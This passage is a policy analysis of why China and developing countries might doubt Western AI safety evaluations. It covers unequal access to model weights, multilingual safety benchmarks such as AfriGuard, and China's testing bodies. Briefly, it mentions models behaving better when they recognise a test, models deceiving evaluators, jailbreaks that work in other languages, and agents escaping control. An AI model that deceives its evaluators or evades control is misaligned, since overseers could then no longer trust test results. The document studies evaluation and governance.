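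Chinese companies have a more direct interest. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written for the Asia Society, an American organisation, describes conversations at that year's World AI Conference. Alvin Wang Graylin reports that the request he heard most often was for Washington to take Chinese firms off its sanctions, export-control and risk lists, and that Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against their designations.

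CAISI's place in the US government gives Chinese companies good reason to worry. CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Entity List, are both part of the Commerce Department. A Chinese company that helped CAISI find weaknesses in its model would be giving them to the department that decides whether to blacklist it. Even accurate results could hurt the company. CAISI might correctly report that a model answers dangerous biology questions, and politicians might use the report to shut out all of the company's products. Some politicians tried something similar with the DeepSeek study.

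However, a hostile motive doesn't make a measurement wrong. CAISI's 2026 reports include findings favorable to Chinese developers, such as V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. Americans who want more cooperation with China also worry about weak safeguards in Chinese models. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued for government talks partly because an evaluation found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused bioweapons requests less reliably than American models.

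China also has a broad idea of security. People close to its regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering export controls on its own advanced models. This makes Xi's complaint less convincing, but it doesn't reduce a Hangzhou company's fear of being blacklisted.

The pretext objection is therefore a good reason for Chinese companies to withhold access, but not a good reason to disbelieve the results. It would be weaker if the US government applied the same pass mark, and the same penalty for failing, to American and Chinese models.

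### The United Nations and selective groups

In January 2025, China's Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that China was ready to discuss robust AI rules under the UN framework (remarks collected in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). In the Action Plan, China asks states to "take the U.N. as the main channel" for AI governance.

The serious concern behind this objection is that testing methods can become international standards without a vote. If the Network's ten members spend five years agreeing on how to measure dangerous capabilities, other countries may find that companies, insurers and regulators already use those methods. China would then have to accept them or pay for a separate system, whereas at the UN it would at least have had a seat from the start.

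Yet China also works outside the UN when that suits it. It founded WAICO and agreed to a separate AI dialogue with the United States. In its May essay, CICIR argued that only China and the United States have the capacity and influence to lead other countries towards an effective framework. That argument is hard to reconcile with a principled objection to small groups. The Action Plan also supports standards work at the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, neither of which is a UN body.

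China's wording doesn't rule out guidance from the Network. Calling one channel the "main" one allows for others, and the 2023 Initiative opposes exclusive groups formed to obstruct other countries from developing AI. Guidance on keeping test logs doesn't obstruct anyone, although the American promise to use the Network against "authoritarian influence" makes that harder to believe.

The Initiative also calls for "consensus-based decision-making". It is sensible for states to agree on a test before anyone runs it, but if they also had to agree on the results, any state could block a finding that embarrassed it. China could block the finding that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack once in ten attempts, and the United States could do the same with an embarrassing result about GPT-5.5.

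The UN objection is a strong argument against a small group making binding rules, but a weak one against believing that group's measurements, because a measurement can be accurate even if the body that made it isn't inclusive.

### Compute for safety testing

Several of the people Graylin met in Shanghai argued that American export controls make Chinese AI less safe. The controls limit sales of advanced AI chips, and laboratories with fewer chips have less computing power for testing. If Washington really cared about safety, they said, it would let them have more computing power.

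Testing does take computing power. UK AISI found that a model can look more capable when testers raise the usual limits on computing, so a laboratory that lacks the computing power for long tests may underestimate its own model. Safety tests also use chip time that laboratories could sell, and Graylin reports that a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from foreign customers who pay to run their models.

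But basic testing costs little. UK AISI estimates that a long simulated attack with DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $1.19, so a thousand attempts would cost about $1,200. Attempts with stronger models or larger budgets would cost more, and a full testing programme also needs staff and purpose-built environments. Still, a company that can train a frontier model can afford thousands of runs like these.

Chip shortages may not be the main obstacle. Graylin found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority. With more chips, they might just train bigger models. They also get around some of the export controls by renting advanced chips abroad, and he says most of their frontier training still happens this way.

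Export controls therefore do raise the cost of testing, but that doesn't explain why a laboratory would do little testing at today's prices. Cost is also an odd reason to refuse a foreign evaluation, since a laboratory that can't afford enough tests of its own should welcome tests that CAISI runs at US taxpayers' expense. The compute argument makes more sense as a bargaining position, in which China offers cooperation on safety in return for chips.

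### Unequal access

Liu Chong, who directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at CICIR, complains that many of the leading American models are closed and that this adds to outside concern about them. His complaint comes close to the strongest objection, which is unrelated to American motives.

A tester with a model's weights can run the model as often as it likes, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and keep the test questions secret from the developer, but a tester using a closed model as a customer has to send its questions to the developer's servers, and the developer can cut off its access.

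Western and Chinese institutions have very different combinations of access.

| Model | CAISI and UK AISI | Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight, after release | Full access to weights | Full access to weights |
| Chinese, before release | None known | Only through the developer or regulators |
| American open-weight, after release | Full access to weights | Full access to weights |
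| American closed, after release | Public version, and by agreement versions without safeguards | At most the public version |
| American closed, before release | By agreement with some developers | None known |

These differences matter most in tests of dangerous abilities, because safeguards interfere with those tests. The leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench with their safeguards off. Suppose the public version of such a model refused nine tasks out of ten. A Chinese laboratory that tested it would record a score of about 8% (0.1 × 76.2) and could not tell how much of the difference was due to refusals. In a mathematics test, where the model has no reason to refuse, the same laboratory could check the American score quite well.

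Some models have no public version to test. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos only a limited release in 2026. CICIR cited Mythos in its May essay as an example of how fast AI was advancing, presumably relying on reports from Anthropic and others with access.

Even if the United States replaced CAISI with a perfectly neutral tester that always reported the true score, China would still be at a disadvantage. Chinese institutions could check the tester's results for Chinese models much more easily than its results for American ones. American officials would also know the weaknesses of both countries' models, while Chinese officials would know mainly those of Chinese models. If the two governments promised to accept each other's results, China would bear the greater burden because it would have to take more on trust.

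An American negotiator could reply, correctly, that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek chose to publish their weights, and according to Graylin their reasons are mostly commercial. That choice explains how the imbalance came about, but it gives the Chinese government no reason to believe a score it can't check for an American model.

A better reply is that access depends on whether a model is open or closed, rather than on which country made it. Anyone in Shanghai can download OpenAI's gpt-oss, and CAISI has no known access to unreleased Chinese models. Neither country has access to the other's models before release. The imbalance appears afterwards, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed.

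That could change soon. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes in DigiChina's forum that Chinese companies are more tempted to close their models as training costs rise, and that publishing models becomes riskier as they grow more powerful. The export controls that Beijing was reportedly considering might also restrict foreign access to China's best models. If Chinese developers closed their models, access would become more equal, but each government would know less about the other's AI.

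The United States also has a serious security reason not to offer China the same access that CAISI has. An American model without its safeguards could be a powerful hacking tool, so lending one to a Chinese state laboratory for testing might create the risk the tests were meant to measure. This rules out giving both governments the same access, but not other forms of equal treatment. A third party that both governments trusted could test both countries' models, or companies could disclose more about their own tests.

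None of these replies refutes the unequal-access argument, but it applies to only part of what the institutes publish. It gives China good reason to withhold judgement on the scores of closed American models in dangerous fields, and on any claim about how far Chinese models lag behind those models, but no reason to doubt CAISI's findings about GLM-5.2, whose weights are available in Beijing.

### Liu Chong's proposal

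Liu proposes that American companies take the lead in disclosing risks. CICIR has links to the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, so his views probably matter more than an ordinary academic's, although they are not an official offer. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, 최's Korean report based on the South China Morning Post, summarised Liu's article at the end of September 2026, soon after Xi and Trump met in the United States.

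Liu wants the two countries to develop a common language for AI risks before they try to write comprehensive rules. They would agree on how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous, what kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident, and when rising risk should make a company slow or stop training. He would rather adjust responses as risks change than set fixed red lines, because the technology moves too fast for a clear boundary between safe and unsafe. Neither side would have to share core technology or model parameters.

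Shared definitions would help even governments that don't trust each other. If CAISI counted an agent's unauthorised login as dangerous autonomy and a Chinese laboratory counted it as a software fault, they could watch the same test and report different results. Leaving parameters out also removes the demand each side would find hardest to meet.

The request for Americans to go first is partly fair. Chinese companies have already opened many of their models to outside testing by publishing the weights, and the leading American companies have not done the same. But published weights don't reveal what a developer found in its own safety tests or which warnings it ignored. In 2025, Concordia judged that Chinese companies' public accounts of how they carry out their safety commitments were still rather generic. Liu could strengthen his proposal by asking Chinese companies to publish their internal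 test results at the same time.

Disclosure would also leave a credibility problem. If OpenAI reported that its newest model had failed to complete a network attack, a Chinese official would have to trust OpenAI instead of CAISI, and might not find the company any more trustworthy.

### China's own reasons for avoiding scrutiny

China also has reasons to keep foreign testers out that its officials are less likely to mention. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials argue that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese security official could easily read this argument for the talks as a reason to oppose them.

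A tester working with a Chinese laboratory might also learn which chips the laboratory uses. Moonshot has allegedly used advanced Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors. If so, Moonshot has a reason to keep the US Commerce Department away from its training records. Foreign tests may also embarrass developers by exposing weak safeguards, and the Chinese government by measuring censorship in the models, as CAISI did with DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking.

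Chinese laboratories aren't used to independent testers at home either. In *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express), the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. American law doesn't either. China would still be giving a foreign agency access that it doesn't require its own companies to give any independent evaluator.

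China may have an unstated motive, such as protecting its secrets, and still be right that access is unequal. Removing the cause of an objection would show how much it matters to China. Suppose OpenAI let a Chinese university run a supervised test on a closed model, with results both sides could see. If Chinese developers still refused to allow any comparable test, unequal access was probably not their main concern.

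### Chinese experts who favour shared testing

Some well-placed Chinese scholars want technical cooperation with the United States. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggests narrower projects, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation. In September, Xiao (2026) added in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that talks can't end the rivalry but can build technical confidence. She noted that the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai had recently begun to talk publicly about artificial general intelligence and the need for safety evaluation.

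Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants the two countries to cooperate on assessing risks that cross borders, such as AI agents escaping human control. In Hong Kong, Wong (2026) supports joint risk assessment in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, joined American scholars on Capitol Hill in April to call for cooperation against existential risks (Tsinghua I-AIIG, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

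Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. He considered this the most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation he came across. Mutual recognition and shared sets of tests also came up in a conference session.

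The scholars' views are encouraging, but Concordia cautions that they are not government policy. In Concordia's summaries, the scholars propose exchanging methods and assessing risks together, but none proposes giving a foreign institute access to an unreleased Chinese model. Graylin also found that people willing to cooperate doubted whether the United States would keep its side of an agreement.

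Methods are still a promising place to start, because both countries face some of the same technical problems. One is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested this as a subject for technical exchanges, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). A Chinese standards committee's latest safety guidance also lists models deceiving their evaluators as a risk. Researchers could work on this together using open-weight models that both sides already have, so nobody would need to hand over an unreleased model. But Kyle Chan of Brookings said at the same event that engagement with China needs a "green light from the top".

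## Developing countries' objections, and where they differ from China's

China has laboratories that can rerun a test on any open-weight model, and its strongest objection concerns the closed American models those laboratories can't access. Most developing countries can't rerun demanding tests on either kind of model. They also have no leading AI company for an American agency to blacklist, so the fear of containment behind many Chinese complaints matters less to them. They will mostly encounter CAISI and UK AISI results when buying AI systems made elsewhere.

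Developing countries' own objections are more practical than China's. These countries had little say in what the institutes test, and the tests neglect their languages. They also lack the people and computing power to check the results. The institutes concentrate on extreme risks, while many people in these countries can't yet use AI at all.

### No say in what gets tested

The Network grew out of the Seoul summit of May 2024, where ten countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the research centre Carnegie India, names India, Brazil and South Africa among the notable absentees. India had joined the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI summit six months earlier, and so had agreed that advanced AI carries serious risks, but it had no part in founding the Network, which now writes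 guidance on measuring them.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar complaint in Shanghai in July 2026. He said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", Kenya's state broadcaster KBC (2026) reported.

The choice of topics also limits what a test can find. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety test for African languages. The team started with the categories of harm in an existing English-language test and in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, then consulted two experts on AI governance in Africa and drew on African policy work. When the team asked models to sort prompts into the ten resulting categories, the models often did worst on systemic and ethical risks, which African policy papers also raise. A test that used only the original categories might have missed this weakness.

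Writing the tests jointly with the United States could resolve much of China's version of this objection, but it would do nothing to address Brazil's or Kenya's. A small country might find a test backed by both great powers even harder to refuse.

Giving every country a say can weaken what they agree to, though. India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first in the series to take place in the Global South, and its declaration attracted by far the most support. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as supporters. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and doesn't commit anyone to any test.

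As with China, Brazil's lack of a say is a much better reason to reject a rule that uses a hacking score to determine what the country may import than to reject the score itself.

### Tests that miss local languages and harms

The language objection has the best evidence behind it. AfriGuard covers ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and isiZulu. For each language, the researchers had Grok 3, an American model from xAI, write about 500 scenarios set in the relevant country, each with two harmless and two harmful requests. Three native speakers then labelled every request as safe or unsafe. Google's software translated the requests from English, and reviewers corrected the translations.

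The researchers tested a range of models on the English and African versions, and another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the answers from 0 to 100. A high safety score means a model handled the risk well, which includes helping with harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones.

| Model | Safety in English | Safety in African languages | Gap | Quality of language in African languages |
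|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 2.1 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 5.1 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 19.0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 66.9 | 47.1 | 19.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 42.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 43.8 | 8.4 |

The best closed model is almost as safe in the African languages as in English. The small open-weight models, which a clinic or school could run cheaply on its own computer, are far less safe in those languages. A ministry that planned to use one of them in Hausa would badly overestimate its safety if it relied on the English score of 76 or 78. The problem affects both Llama, which is American, and Qwen, which is Chinese. On the simpler task of telling safe requests from unsafe ones, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash also did about 15% worse in the African languages.

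GPT-5.6 Luna's lead deserves some caution because the judge came from the same company, though the researchers had people check a sample of the judge's work.

Azime and colleagues also found that models often failed to help with harmful requests only because they couldn't write the language properly. If a model responds to a request for a bomb recipe in garbled Wolof, a tester who counts only harmful answers will record it as safe, but the next version may write good Wolof and provide the recipe. The researchers therefore warn that refusal tests that ignore language quality can overestimate safety.

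The evidence from South Asia supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used 500 prompts about local harms, such as caste discrimination and religious hatred, along with harmless questions for comparison. Native speakers translated them into 12 languages. The study tested ten models, several of them old by 2026, and had GPT-4o label each answer as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. A model's answers to all versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time.

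This figure probably understates the models' consistency. If a model behaved identically in all 12 languages but the automated judge mislabelled one answer in ten, all 12 labels would be correct only about 28% of the time (0.9^12). GPT-4o's labels agreed reasonably well with human annotators' labels, but far from perfectly.

A small model from the French company Mistral refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. At that rate, a public service using the model would refuse to answer more than half of the harmless questions it received in that language.

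The Western institutes have started to work on this problem. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports the results of the Network's joint test. Safeguards against jailbreaks were generally weaker in languages other than English, and the two models tested differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili.

At the India summit, 13 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian company Sarvam AI, promised to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak et al., 2026) describes this as the first commitment of its kind, though it isn't binding. It also leaves the testing to the companies, so a Senegalese ministry would have to rely on a developer's own account of how its product behaves in Wolof.

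The language objection is very strong against English-only tests of refusals, bias or medical advice, but weak against most hacking tests, because code that takes over a server in Nairobi works the same way whatever language the attacker speaks.

### Nobody to check the result

AfriGuard also shows how hard it is for poorer countries to build an independent test. Many of its authors belong to Masakhane, a community of researchers working on African languages, but they relied on American companies at nearly every step. An xAI model wrote the scenarios, Google translated them and an OpenAI model judged the answers. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, helped pay for the work, and Google's and OpenAI's models were among those tested. A government that wanted a test free of American influence would find this one hard to copy, though none of this means that the results are biased.

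To limit costs, the researchers tried five instructions on the free models in the sorting tasks but only one on the paid models. Judging was also expensive, so they had the judge score answers from only a selection of the models.

A long simulated attack can cost less than $100 to run, so computing power is not always the main obstacle. It is much harder to find people who can set up the network, notice when the model cheats and read the logs. For language tests, a government also needs skilled native speakers. AfriGuard employed 30, three for each language.

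A small team can still catch some mistakes. Suppose an institute published 1,000 prompts with a model's answers and the institute's label for each answer, and one label in ten was wrong. A team that rechecked 20 randomly chosen labels would find at least one error about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). Two graduates in Kampala could do that in an afternoon, but not for CAISI's PortBench, whose tests are secret, or for questions about biological weapons.

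Developing countries' position differs most from China's on the capacity to test models. People in Malawi can download the weights of GLM-5.2 just as people in Beijing can, but they still need the hardware and skill to test them. Publishing the weights of more models would therefore do much to address China's objection, but not Malawi's.

Training helps, but slowly. Kenya's Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology (JKUAT, 2026) says it is a founding member of a UN-supported network for developing AI skills, which opened in July. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, according to *World AI Conference*, Wu's (2026) report for the state broadcaster CGTN. Spread evenly over 130 countries, that is about eight places a year for each.

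### Extreme risks, when the need is access

Successive AI summits have moved away from AI safety, the subject the institutes were founded to study. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The New Delhi text deals at length with affordable access, skills and energy, and discusses testing only under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI".

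The list of signatories doesn't show that developing countries have rejected safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement but signed the New Delhi one. By then, the United States had removed "safety" from the name of its own institute. Leaving the word out suited several governments, for different reasons.

Xiong (2026), writing in the left-wing Orinoco Tribune, argues for putting access first. He relies on Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, who argues that people can't judge whether AI is improving a society by a model's size or a company's valuation. Shen would measure the efficiency of public administration, for example, or how well AI serves local farming, health and education. By that standard, a health minister in Accra would learn almost nothing from a report that one model trails another by eight months.

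That is a fair criticism of the relevance of the institutes' work, which Cash and Clark called salience, but it has little to do with whether the results are true. It also sets up a choice that a government doesn't really face. Many hospitals and local banks in developing countries have small, poorly defended networks of the kind that Kimi K3 could sometimes take over. A minister who wants AI in rural clinics also needs to know whether the system gives safe advice in the patient's language, so wider access creates a need for more testing of a different kind.

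China's complaint about American export controls sounds similar, but Chinese companies want advanced chips to train and run competitive models, while the signatories in New Delhi mostly asked for AI they could afford to use and adapt.

### Five countries that don't form a bloc

The five countries below belong to different clubs, and their memberships don't line up with a choice between Washington and Beijing.

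| Country | Public institute for AI safety | Endorsed the New Delhi Declaration | Founder of WAICO | In the Network | In BRICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes, announced in 2025 | Yes, as host | Not named in news reports | No | Yes |
| Brazil | None known | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kenya | None known | Yes | Listed by some, unconfirmed | Yes | No |
| Indonesia | None known | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
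| South Africa | None known | Not listed | Named in one partisan account | No | Yes |

**India** has the most capacity and wants to set its own terms. It was aiming to have 100,000 advanced chips for public use by the end of 2026. Singh and colleagues describe its summit as a bid for a "third way" between the major AI powers. The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that India prefers flexible governance adapted to local needs over strict, uniform international rules, and that it still struggles to get access to the most powerful models. India could plausibly use a foreign evaluation result as one input to its own assessment, but it would probably resist an agreement that required it to act on such results.

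Brazil and Indonesia both signed the founding agreement of WAICO, China's organisation, five months after endorsing the New Delhi Declaration alongside the United States. Joining WAICO hasn't stopped either country from working with others. Nor does it show what they think of a CAISI score, since WAICO's founders were not voting on anyone's evaluations.

**South Africa's** position is less clear. It isn't on the Indian ministry's list, which gives no reason for the absence. Xiong names it as a founder of WAICO, but The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, a Reuters report, says only that ten African countries signed.

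Kenya belongs to the Network. Some published lists also put it among WAICO's founders, but that is doubtful. KBC, Kenya's state broadcaster, named five of China's co-signatories in its report on the founding but not Kenya, which would be a strange omission if the government had signed. More countries joined in the following weeks, and Fudan University (2026) reported that Kenya's neighbour Tanzania signed on 31 July.

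Kenya is forming AI partnerships with other countries. At the India summit, it agreed with Italy and India to develop AI tools for Africa, starting with 15 pilot applications and growing to 100, according to New Kerala's *Italy-India-Kenya AI Pact to Drive Inclusive Innovation Across Africa* (2026). At the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025, it led the adoption of the first global resolution on AI and environmental sustainability, a subject that neither CAISI nor UK AISI is known for testing. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, says in The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* that he wants the country to move from being "merely a user to a creator of technology".

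Kenya's seat in the Network should make British results easier to accept in Kenya than in Indonesia, because Kenyan officials can question the methods while members are still discussing them. The seat is weaker evidence that Africa as a whole has a voice, because Kenyan officials can't speak for Hausa and Wolof speakers in West Africa.

In July 2025, BRICS leaders meeting in Rio de Janeiro called for AI governance with the United Nations at its core and for more access and training for developing countries. China, India and Brazil all had to agree to that text, so it is a poorer guide to their differences than their national choices are. At the 2026 BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the group, according to The Daily Jagran. His proposal is not evidence of what the other members will accept.

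The UN record has the same limitation. All five countries went along with the General Assembly's August 2025 decision to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but it was made without a vote, so no country had to take a side.

### Would they reject Western results?

There is very little evidence on whether developing countries would reject Western evaluations unless they took part in them, though people on both sides of the debate tend to assume they would. There is no well-known case of a regulator, central bank or ministry in one of these countries relying on an evaluation by CAISI or UK AISI, or refusing to. Reliance could easily go unnoticed, since an official who reads a British report before choosing a supplier has no need to cite it.

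In early 2025, India's finance ministry told staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices because confidential documents might leak. The ministry treated an American and a Chinese product alike, and its decision shows that a government can restrict AI products without first evaluating how capable they are.

The New Delhi Declaration hints at what these governments would accept. Its signatories recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that countries can adapt to their own circumstances. Singh and colleagues report that the summit's working group on safety had proposed an "AI Safety Commons" for testing and evaluation in the Global South, apparently the same idea under a different name. Governments that endorse such a collection are willing to use tests developed by others, but they haven't said that they would accept others' judgments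 of AI systems.

A government with no testers of its own has few options. It can ban a product, as the Indian ministry did for its staff, but banning every AI system would keep AI out of its clinics. It can trust the developer, but the developer has a product to sell. It can pay a university to run a limited test, and AfriGuard shows that this works for questions about language. For a model's ability to hack a network or help make a weapon, it has to rely on someone else's evaluation or go without one.

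A country without its own testing institute can at least rely on more than one foreign tester. If CAISI and a Chinese laboratory both reported that a model gives away passwords, a ministry in Jakarta could be fairly confident that it does, since the two have opposite incentives to distort their findings. If they disagreed, the ministry would know which claim to examine more closely. This costs far less than building an institute, but it only works if rival testers examine the same models and publish their results.

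Relying on a result in this way counts as use, the second degree of acceptance, even if the ministry had nothing better. But it is little evidence that the ministry trusts the tester. If WAICO offered free evaluations next year, a government that had used British results only because it had no alternative might quickly switch.

A more convincing sign of acceptance would be a government giving up something it wanted because of a foreign test, such as dropping the cheapest model because the test found it unsafe. Another would be a government continuing to use the results after it had a real alternative.

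### Would Chinese-led testing meet the same objections?

China starts with an advantage on voice because WAICO included its founding members from the beginning, but membership doesn't guarantee them a say in its tests. At the 2026 Shanghai conference, Fudan University presented an index of AI governance from the perspective of the Global South. Its vice president, Chen Zhimin, told CGTN that the university's reports showed the positions of "China and the Global South, and also solutions we provide". A Brazilian official could reasonably ask who had consulted Brazil. If Fudan or a Chinese laboratory chose the tests alone, it would face the same objection as CAISI.

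Nothing suggests that Chinese testers would do better on language. A test in Mandarin and English would leave out Yoruba, just as a test in English alone would. Qwen3.5 4B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had weak results in African languages, which suggests that Chinese developers have no special advantage there either.

Chinese open-weight models and training places would help with the shortage of skills and tools, but a country without its own testers still could not check a Chinese score, particularly if the tests ran on Chinese cloud services. Shen himself warns against exporting closed platforms that tie a country to one supplier, and a government that depended on Beijing for the model, the cloud and the evaluation would be tied in this way.

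China's public message fits developing countries' demand for access much better than CAISI's does. Xi presents AI as a public good for all humanity, while CAISI is meant to protect American dominance. But the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework covers much the same extreme risks that Western institutes study, so a health minister in Accra who found CAISI's reports irrelevant would have little more use for evaluations based on it.

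## Who could test and speak for China

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected Washington and Beijing to exchange best practices on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two governments had agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). CAISI is the obvious American participant in any exchange about testing, but China has no clear equivalent. One Chinese organisation speaks for the country on AI safety, several others test models, and a regulator decides which AI services can open to the public.

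### CnAISDA

China's official counterpart to the Western institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. The summit's list of side events described CnAISDA as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025).

CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions. Two are universities, Tsinghua and Peking. Four are research institutes: the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). The other two are think tanks under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT): the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications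 Technology (CAICT).

The people behind CnAISDA have more standing than the organisation. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that if people do nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, one of the scholars who visited Capitol Hill in April, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, introduced CnAISDA to foreign readers in a newspaper article, although CnAISDA's website did not mention her in mid-2025. All three work at Tsinghua, which also provides the organisation's address and phone number.

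Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support", but she didn't say which part of the government supports it. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the most detailed study of the organisation, could not determine this either. The same researchers' follow-up that October, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* in AI Frontiers, reported that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, had publicly confirmed the government's backing. CnAISDA can therefore credibly claim to represent China abroad, but nothing suggests that its promises would bind a ministry or a company such as DeepSeek.

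CnAISDA's influence over companies looks weak. In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. When CnAISDA presented a slightly stronger version in July 2025, DeepSeek did not sign it.

In their June 2025 study, Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and does not test models itself. They think a coalition suited the government because it avoided a choice between groups in Beijing and Shanghai that had been competing to become China's AI safety institute. The October follow-up added that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. UK AISI, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

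As of mid-2026, CnAISDA still did not evaluate models itself, although several of its members did, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. It is less clear whether the network still lacks staff and money, but there is no public sign that it has acquired either. It relied on its members to hold its main event at the 2026 World AI Conference, and three of the event's four co-hosts were Tsinghua institutes.

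### The Shanghai meeting

That event was a closed-door meeting on 18 July 2026 about evaluation, standards and cooperation. The Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue heads, reports in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) that more than 70 people attended, including science officials from foreign embassies and members of conference delegations from the United Kingdom, the United States, India, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Korea. The institute does not name anyone from CAISI or UK AISI, so the meeting is weak evidence of contact between the testing bodies.

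Yao described his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation, and said "reproducible evaluations" help build trust. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for judging how mature an organisation's safety practices are.

The participants also discussed "mutual recognition of standards", which is more modest than mutual recognition of results. If Britain and China recognised each other's standards for a hacking test, each would accept that the other's procedure was sound but could still insist on running the test itself.

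Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's AI evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. He made the suggestion at the first meeting of a new AI safety group within TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. He became the group's chair in March 2026. His suggestion doesn't commit China to anything, but the people he made it to will help write the country's AI safety standards.

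### CAICT's tests

CAICT, one of the two MIIT think tanks, runs the most regular official tests in China. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and recruits companies through the industry alliance that drew up the safety commitments. For the 2026 round, it invited Chinese companies to register their models, planned to test them in June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish results (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

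In July 2025 CAICT published results from a test of how safely models handle computer code. The test sorted 15 models into four grades. Nine of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai's GLM family and two from DeepSeek.

| CAICT's grade | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Eleven of the 15 models were in the two worst grades, so CAICT can't have designed the test simply to make Chinese companies look good. The test did not include any American models. In a separate test for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), all 15 models had a rate above 10% (ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*).

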